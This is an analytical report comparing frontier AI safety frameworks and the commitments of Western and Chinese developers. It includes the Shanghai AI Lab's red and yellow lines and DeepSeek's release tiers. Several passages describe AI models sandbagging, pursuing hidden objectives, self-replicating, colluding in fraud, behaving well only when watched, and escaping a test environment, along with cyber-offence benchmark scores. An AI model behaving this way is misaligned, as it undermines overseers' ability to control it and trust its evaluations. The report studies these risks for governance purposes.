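OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached its High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve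 the decision if the case for release depends heavily on the argument that other firms' models pose similar risks.

Finally, the developer reports what it found. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must disclose each redaction in the public version. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment alone.

Not every framework contains all of these steps. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some form of deployment safeguard and accountability provision.

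### The documents side by side

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has counterparts to some of these elements, but few that deal with the same risks.

| Element | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind (December 2025) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Both: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research. Google DeepMind also: radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, misalignment | Data poisoning, leaks, bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements" |
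| Thresholds | Four, described in words | OpenAI: High and Critical. Google DeepMind: "Critical Capability Levels" | "Realistic" baselines, undefined |
| Test timing | Reports every three to six months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable release | A timetable in each framework | Before each release or update |
| Safeguards tied to results | Named protections for help with known weapons; broader plans at higher thresholds | Safeguards for models that reach a threshold | None |
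| Stopping rule | Delay promised in two situations, both limited to models past the AI research threshold | Conditions for halting deployment and development | None |
| Security of model weights | Existing controls kept or improved; stronger security recommended to the whole industry at higher thresholds | Included in both | No mention; general infrastructure security |
| Outside review | Required for a heavily redacted report on a model past the AI research threshold, or if the trust asks | Intention to use outside as well as internal oversight | Oversight by "all stakeholders", no procedure |
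| Public reporting | Redacted Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals | Published frameworks | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks |

The AIIA text may require more frequent testing than Anthropic's policy does. Taken literally, it requires a round of testing by red-team specialists before every update, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a new published analysis only when a release is significantly more capable than earlier models. However, the AIIA tests need not look for dangerous capabilities.

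The Western frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cover, and OpenAI does not list manipulation. A Chinese company copying a Western framework would have to choose among these different lists of risks.

### A model that helps novices towards a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it in a month. The developer runs an uplift trial with volunteers who have only basic scientific training, using harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for steps towards a known pathogen. The volunteers with the model get much further than those with a search engine. The testers conclude that the model would significantly help a novice towards a biological weapon.

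If the developer is OpenAI, the result probably puts the model at High. The company may continue to develop the model if it has appropriate security controls, but it may not release the model until it has built safeguards against this kind of misuse and satisfied itself that they work. If the model had reached Critical, OpenAI would also have needed safeguards to continue developing it.

Google DeepMind would need more than the same trial to decide whether a model had reached its threshold, which depends on additional expected harm. The company would also have to estimate how many people might use the model in this way and how much damage they could do. If it concluded that the harm would be severe, the model would have reached the first weapons level and would need mitigations. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

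At Anthropic, the model would cross the threshold for known weapons. The company would then have to apply its ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which it already maintains for existing models. These include:

- classifiers at least as robust as its first generation of them
- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers
- red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and monitoring for new threats
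- security controls to protect the weights.

Anthropic has also built an automated red-teaming system to test its biological-weapons classifiers. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had compared the system with the outsiders who attacked the classifiers between April and September. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders combined, and judged that it had done so. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, though Anthropic set the goal and assessed the result itself.

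If a model had crossed only the weapons threshold and its protections proved inadequate, Anthropic's policy would be less strict than OpenAI's. Anthropic expects to be able to argue convincingly that the model will not make its users or people who steal it significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee this. Its specific promises to delay a model apply only past the AI research threshold. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Releasing the model without the ASL-3 protections would go against Anthropic's stated plan, but the policy does not commit the company to withhold the model until those protections are adequate.

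An AIIA signatory might not have run the trial, since the commitments do not mention weapons. If it had, it would have had to follow whatever process it had set out under Commitment I for identifying and reducing risks, and disclose the potential risk to the public. A conscientious company could read these clauses as a reason to fix the problem before release, but another could add a paragraph to its terms of service and release the model on schedule, and it would be hard to show that it had broken its commitments.

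The transparency clauses could even do some harm, because signatories promise to share their research findings with the public without the Seoul text's exception for dangerous information. A signatory that published its trial in full might show others which parts of the work the model makes easier. A sensible company would leave those details out, but the commitments don't require it to.

If the developer plans to release the weights, OpenAI's rule becomes difficult to satisfy, because the company would need safeguards that users could not easily remove. An AIIA signatory would need only "appropriate" measures. The regulator, the CAC, might still block the release, but the company would not have promised to withhold it.

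### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

A framework can contain every step and still leave the developer free to do almost anything. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at the non-profit SaferAI, examined how far the twelve published frameworks commit their developers. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

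The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The youth of the field explains only part of this result. The researchers acknowledge that aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices, so they also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

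| Area | Median | Best practice across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. In the benchmark, a tolerance combines a probability with a severity, such as a stated yearly chance of an accident that kills more than a certain number of people. The frameworks mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead. In the biological case, OpenAI may release its model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but without a figure or another measurable condition, an outsider cannot show that the remaining risk is too high. The company could therefore keep its promise and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

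Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks also leave companies discretion over major decisions, including whether to pause, through phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. For loss of control, they typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. Several measured their risk relative to competitors', which could allow them all to lower their standards together.

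The AIIA text goes further than most of the Western frameworks on one criterion by requiring signatories to designate a leader responsible for AI safety. The frameworks' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail. The comparison is loose because the AIIA text does not specify how senior the leader must be or whether they can stop a launch.

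The scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present but did not assess its quality. The grading also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was lead author of the earlier work that supplied the benchmark. A different team might well have produced different percentages. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on judgement, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a measurable limit.

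### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

The highest-scoring framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, changed substantially two months later. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need stronger ones. This was close to the Seoul stopping rule. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped the general pledge.

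Anthropic argues that one company cannot keep overall risk low by itself. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* adds that Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead to voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws, but that this had only partly happened.

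Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. If it is ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

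The July version of Anthropic's policy is looser than The Indian Express suggests. The newspaper describes the change as a decision not to stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, but the policy does not require a competitor to have released anything. The first promise does not apply if Anthropic merely lacks clear evidence that its rivals are well behind, and the second does not apply if even one relevant competitor is careless. Both promises are therefore least likely to apply in a close race with a reckless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

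Anthropic's argument has some merit when the danger comes from AI progress as a whole, since a pause by one company might barely slow that progress. It is weaker for biological risks. If a rival's model has working classifiers and Anthropic's does not, releasing Anthropic's model adds a new danger, however advanced the rival is. This may be why Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do.

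Reactions to the rewrite were mainly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between laboratories and governments harder, though he credits the company for announcing the change openly. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and it values the new reports, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

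On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its new policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

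On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

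The policy probably did not require any of this. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim a clear lead. Anthropic chose to pause and could choose differently next time. In the same essay, Amodei called for slowing AI by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His proposal is close to the rule Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, except that it would apply to everyone.

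### Wording and obligation

The AIIA commitments differ from the Western frameworks mostly in how specific their wording is. The Western frameworks name particular dangers and at least some of the steps the company will take when a model reaches them. Given the same test result, OpenAI must withhold its model until it has addressed the risk, Anthropic must apply named protections, and an AIIA signatory must follow its own procedures and disclose a potential risk. Specific wording also makes lapses visible. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's deadline. An AIIA signatory could not report such a lapse because the AIIA text sets no deadlines.

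The gap in obligation is narrower, because the Western frameworks are also voluntary and the developers can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between late February and early July 2026. One revised the threshold for novel weapons, and two revised the threshold for automated research. A developer that can change a threshold is not firmly bound by it, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, since it found the automated research threshold hard to define.

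California has made some of these promises enforceable, whereas the AIIA text has no penalties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. They add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and that a company that promises less is less likely to commit one. The fines also may not apply to the best-known documents. Anthropic handles the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

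Outside review is another difference, though a limited one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement because Anthropic had given METR extensive private data and allowed it to publish its conclusions. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose the removals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. The AIIA's "oversight of all stakeholders" gives no outsider a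 right to data or to publish a dissenting view.

CAICT could remove much of the difference in wording with a few sentences. It would need to define the baselines in Commitment I, add weapons, cyberattack and loss of control to the tests in Commitment II, and specify what a company must do when a model fails. The Chinese text would then be close to OpenAI's, and it could be stricter than Anthropic's on biological weapons. These changes would not provide an outside reviewer or a penalty, and a signatory could still decide for itself that its model had passed.

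## The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework with red and yellow lines

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework v1.0. It advises developers on how to identify severe risks from general-purpose models, where to set limits, and when to stop. CAICT's revised commitments lacked such thresholds and a stopping rule. In form, the framework is the closest Chinese counterpart to those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework of its kind, but as a co-author it is not a neutral source.

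At the 2024 conference, Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented a "45-degree law", under which AI safety should advance in proportion to capability. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. The law is an aspiration, since nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. Zhou also suggested a yellow line for warnings and a red line as a limit, and the framework turns these into a procedure.

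### The six stages

The framework covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, in that order.

Identification starts from four domains. The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, gives each domain its own source of threat:

- Misuse: outsiders deliberately exploit a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control: the model itself tends to undermine human control.
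- Accidents: operators make mistakes, or the model misjudges a situation, in safety-critical infrastructure.
- Systemic risk: widely used AI fits badly with existing technology, economies and institutions.

The last two go beyond the weapons, cyberattacks and automated research that most Western frameworks focus on. Loss of control can be passive, when people gradually give up oversight, or active, when a system works against them. The framework deals mainly with the active kind.

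The developer then breaks each risk down into the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability (E-T-C). In a cyberattack, the environment might be the tools and networks the model can reach, the source a criminal, and the capability finding flaws in software. Separating the three is useful because the same capability can be harmless in an isolated research system but dangerous in an agent with internet access.

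After setting its thresholds, the developer analyses how a threat could lead to harm. The framework recommends established methods such as event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial event, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its causes. For evaluation, the developer compares the results with the thresholds and puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the mitigation. Governance covers oversight of the whole process. The laboratory also recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

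### What each line triggers

A red line is an intolerable threshold and a yellow line is an early warning. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first companion technical report, also describes a red line as marking an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as marking a concrete scenario that could contribute to it.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
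|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen mitigations and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk |

The report defines its self-replication scenario concretely enough for testers to check each part. An agent replicates when it "autonomously deploys a complete, functional replica of itself" by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without human supervision. A copy that does not run, or that needs a person's help, does not count. The AIIA's promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" includes no comparable criteria.

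Red lines are probably harder to apply. Because a laboratory can't stage a catastrophe, someone has to judge how likely one is from tests of staged threatening scenarios. The stopping rule is also loose, because the report requires the suspension of "development and/or deployment", so a developer could withdraw a red-zone model from sale and keep training it. "Adequately mitigated" is no easier for an outsider to check than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

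The framework would still have made a difference in the earlier example. A model that helps novices towards a biological weapon would probably have crossed a yellow line, so a developer following the framework would have had to strengthen the model's safeguards and restrict access to it.

### The first evaluations

For the 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models available by 10 July that year. Eight were Chinese, with six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The others were four Llama models from Meta, two models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. None came from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments.

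The laboratory first ran 12 benchmarks of general ability so that it could compare risk with capability. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini both scored 86.7, while Meta's smallest Llama scored 6.7. The laboratory then tested the models for risks in seven areas.

| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden item; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
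| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusal of inappropriate requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
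| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Pursuing a hidden objective while appearing to follow the official one | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud together | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign zones for collusion because it considers this a systemic risk, which it cannot judge from a model's capability alone. The tests did not cover accidents, the framework's remaining domain.

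Under the framework, the persuasion result meant that most of these models needed stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, but their developers had already released them. Of the 18 models, 13 were open-weight, so nobody could withdraw them. A yellow line works as an early warning only if someone tests the model before release, and only the developer can ensure that.

The biological result is harder to interpret because the laboratory could not establish whether most models had crossed the yellow line. It wanted detailed threat modelling before claiming more. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, several companies had similar doubts about their own models that year and added safeguards before release because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The Shanghai framework does not settle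 how to treat a model that may or may not be in the yellow zone. A cautious developer would treat the doubt as a warning, but the rule as the laboratory summarises it would also let a less cautious developer keep its model in the green zone until the threat modelling was complete.

The green results for AI research also cover less than they appear to. Western thresholds in this area mostly concern how far AI speeds up research, whereas the Shanghai test checks for a hidden objective. A model could therefore speed up research enormously and still pass, as long as it had no hidden objective in doing so.

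A green result for deception is weak evidence of safety, whoever runs the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaved well only under observation would look safe, and if it also hid its abilities, its scores in the other risk areas would understate them. The laboratory also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores than older ones on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, which is a further reason for caution.

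### The update of February 2026

The second technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), is version 1.5. It keeps five of the seven risk areas and drops collusion and biological and chemical risks. The laboratory may have had practical reasons for dropping them, but the update does not follow up on the area where it had been least sure of its 2025 result.

The laboratory's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists 13 models, eight of them Chinese. ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu appear for the first time, and DeepSeek is no longer listed. The Western models are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 4.

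For cyber offence, the laboratory used PACEbench, a benchmark with four kinds of task. A model has to exploit a single known vulnerability, find the vulnerable machines among safe ones, chain several attacks together, or get past active defences. The summary gives scores for ten models, where 1 would mean complete success:

| Model | Single flaw | Mixed machines | Chained attack | Active defences | Overall |
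|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
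| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored a little over half as much as Claude. No model completed a full multi-stage attack, and the laboratory concludes that autonomous offensive ability was still limited. It also states that every model failed against production-grade defences, which conflicts with the scores of 0.333 for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. Grok 4's score is surprisingly low for a leading developer's model. The model may have refused the tasks or worked badly with the laboratory's testing agent, and in either case the score would be a poor measure of what a determined attacker could get from it.

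In the persuasion tests, models shifted people's opinions in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts. The laboratory counted a shift of any size as a success, so these figures do not show whether the models changed anyone's mind on anything important. In simulated votes among AI agents, manipulation succeeded 65% to 94% of the time.

The update also tests countermeasures. In one, an attacking agent looks for flaws in a system and a defending agent repairs them, over several rounds. The stronger models reached a defence rate of at least 90% by the fifth round. Another trains models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. Both measures protect the target of an attack but don't make a dangerous model less able to attack other systems or persuade people, so they can't replace the controlled deployment that the yellow zone requires.

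The two reports don't show a reliable trend because both the models and the cyber tests changed. The online summary gives scores but not zones, so it does not show whether Claude's 0.335 counts as green or yellow. The results also became outdated quickly. The newest models in the update date from December 2025, and by August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that the risk indices on Concordia's separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

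### What it borrows

The framework's sequence of identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation follows ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, which calls the last step "treatment". The framework refers developers to ISO/IEC 31010:2019, which covers risk assessment techniques, for modelling methods. Members of an ISO or IEC committee would therefore recognise much of the framework's vocabulary. But those standards describe a process that any organisation can use and leave each one to set its own limits, such as how much assistance with a pathogen is too much.

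Part of the framework draws on the practice of AI developers, and Concordia AI notes the resemblance to their frameworks. The first technical report cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces frontier risks, and the laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, open-source software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The yellow and red lines roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical levels, but OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do, while E-T-C also considers who might use the model and where.

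Personal contacts probably helped. A member of Concordia AI was in the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also includes contributors from Concordia, alongside others from Oxford, MIT and SaferAI.

### Who follows it

The framework is not binding. Concordia AI describes it as a guideline for model developers, and the laboratory has no power over Alibaba, DeepSeek or OpenAI. Its release did not put a Chinese company on METR's December 2025 list, possibly because METR was counting developers' own policies and the framework is closer to a template for one.

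Claims that others have adopted the framework have little support. Zhou's Tsinghua University web page lists the first technical report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but names none. An institution could use the report's tests without accepting the framework's red lines, so even a named example would not be enough to show that the framework had been adopted.

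The strongest sign of commercial interest came in November 2026, when Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors are five people from Concordia and three from Z.AI, so a leading Chinese developer had put staff to work on the kind of model for which controlled deployment is most difficult. This shows engagement with the approach, but not adoption of the Shanghai framework. The document is separate and has no contributor from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the involvement of three employees does not by itself commit Z.AI to hold back a model.

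The framework has had more success with officials. At the 2025 conference Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning agency, praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking on frontier safety. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, published a commentary on the CAC's website about what appears to be TC260's risk framework. He welcomed a shift from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Zhou, who co-wrote the first technical report, has a more formal role as chairman of TC260's working group on AI. He can raise the red and yellow lines where China drafts its AI security standards, although the group's other members need not accept them.

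## What Chinese developers have done since signing

Unlike the Shanghai framework, the AIIA and Seoul commitments are promises that the companies made themselves. Most of the evidence on whether the companies have kept them comes from public records, such as test results and published policies, which exist for only some of the promises.

### The disclosures of July 2025

The safety practices that eighteen AIIA signatories disclosed in July 2025 were self-reported, and outsiders can check little under most of the six headings. Only a company's own staff know whether its risk team can delay a launch or whether specialists red-team every update. An auditor could verify the encryption and the penetration tests, but the AIIA text does not require an audit. The transparency commitment is easier to check because it requires public disclosure.

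The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for public safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found specific results for a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks or its rate of harmful output, for 31 releases (3.6%). Nine of these had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

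The 3.6% figure doesn't measure compliance, because the count begins three years before either set of commitments, includes Moonshot and StepFun, which had signed neither, and gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. Under the AIIA text, companies should disclose their safety measures and their models' limits, which they can do without publishing a score. A company that published nothing may still have run tests in private.

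SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattack, biology and loss of control. This finding matters more for frontier risk than the previous one, and minor variants can't explain it because it covers only the leading models.

### The frameworks owed under the Seoul commitments

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were due to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. AI Frontiers reported in autumn 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled its commitments. In December 2025, none was on METR's list of published frameworks.

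Z.ai had not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, had sent the company a survey about its safety frameworks. Z.ai replied, so it had a chance to mention any framework it had. Since then, the closest it has come is the open-weight framework that its staff wrote with Concordia AI. Z.ai could meet much of its obligation by adopting that document as company policy.

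METR's December list is the latest solid evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI, because the Future of Life Institute grades neither company. All three companies have accepted the Seoul stopping rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to it until that company publishes its thresholds.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it has published something closer to a framework than Z.ai has. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek released a summary of its policy on "systemic risk", a term it uses interchangeably with frontier risk, on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Of these, the AIIA text mentions only loss of control, and only loosely.

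DeepSeek tests a model in each of the four areas. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the tests should establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier for each area.

| Tier | Position relative to other models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
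| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines; strict mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without external guardrails; committee approval. DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line; committee approval |

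Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, so the tests without guardrails are a better guide to what DeepSeek would be releasing.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. The AIIA commitments have no such stopping rule. A new ethics committee of at least seven people decides on L2 and L3 models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Its members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts when necessary. Several of these teams presumably want the launch to go ahead, and the published descriptions mention no vote for outsiders.

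A more basic weakness is that the tiers depend on what other developers have released. If a rival's open-weight model already gave novices more help towards a biological weapon than the model in the earlier example, DeepSeek's model would fall into L1 and avoid the red-line analysis. Each competitor's release could therefore raise the amount of help a model can give before that analysis applies. SaferAI's researchers found the same flaw in some Western frameworks. DeepSeek does record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which might catch the problem if the assessment of L1 models gives the cumulative contribution enough weight.

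Accounts of DeepSeek's policy also differ on how L1 models compare with the strongest open-weight model. 程 describes them as lower in risk, while Yicai Global and IT之家 describe them as less capable. A less capable model with poor safeguards could count as L1 under the second description but not the first.

The policy should at least make DeepSeek easier to check. It commits the company to publishing a model card with every general-purpose model it releases. Each card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why the company released the model. DeepSeek's next few model cards will show whether it keeps this commitment.

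DeepSeek had already commissioned one outside assessment. On 25 November, Concordia AI published a study of the systemic risks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. If "0813" is the version's date, the study came more than three months later, too late to affect the release. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, has also assessed version 4.1. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun found that the model improved greatly on earlier DeepSeek models and came close to leading closed models in several areas, but sometimes prioritized finishing its task over the restrictions on it. Global Times is a state newspaper and Fangcun has a commercial interest in AI safety, so neither is disinterested, but an article meant to flatter DeepSeek would probably have left out the finding about restrictions.

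### Release decisions and reorganisations in 2026

Z.ai took the clearest practical step of the year in August 2026, when it launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it did so because of the cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) ranks the model close to American models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai also offered to let open-source maintainers scan their code with a GLM model. Delaying the release of the weights gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can run the model on their own machines.

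Z.ai has since posted the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and it conceded at the launch that it could not control how people modified them. A user there complains in *More refusals than 5.2* that the new model refuses more requests than its predecessor, though one complaint is only slight evidence of stronger safeguards.

Z.ai showed restraint in staging the release, since it gave up some of the attention that an immediate open release would have brought. But this was a single decision, and Z.ai had published no threshold that required the delay, so nobody outside the company can predict whether it would delay a more dangerous successor.

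Moonshot AI has signed neither set of commitments, but it has also moved towards limiting misuse. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American government institutes jointly evaluated the model's cyber capabilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August, K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at the UK institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). By the end of October, Concordia AI was reporting that Kimi had curbed offensive cyber use. Any limits on Moonshot's own service would not apply to copies of K3 already downloaded.

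ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety seems to do less frontier safety work than its name suggests. It reportedly ranks alongside Seed, the group's AI research arm, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) traces it to a data team set up in 2023, and describes its work as sourcing, synthesising and cleaning data, and evaluating data quality. This work can affect how safely a model behaves, but none of it tests for dangerous capabilities. The reorganisation might still matter if the department's head, the former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei, can delay a model.

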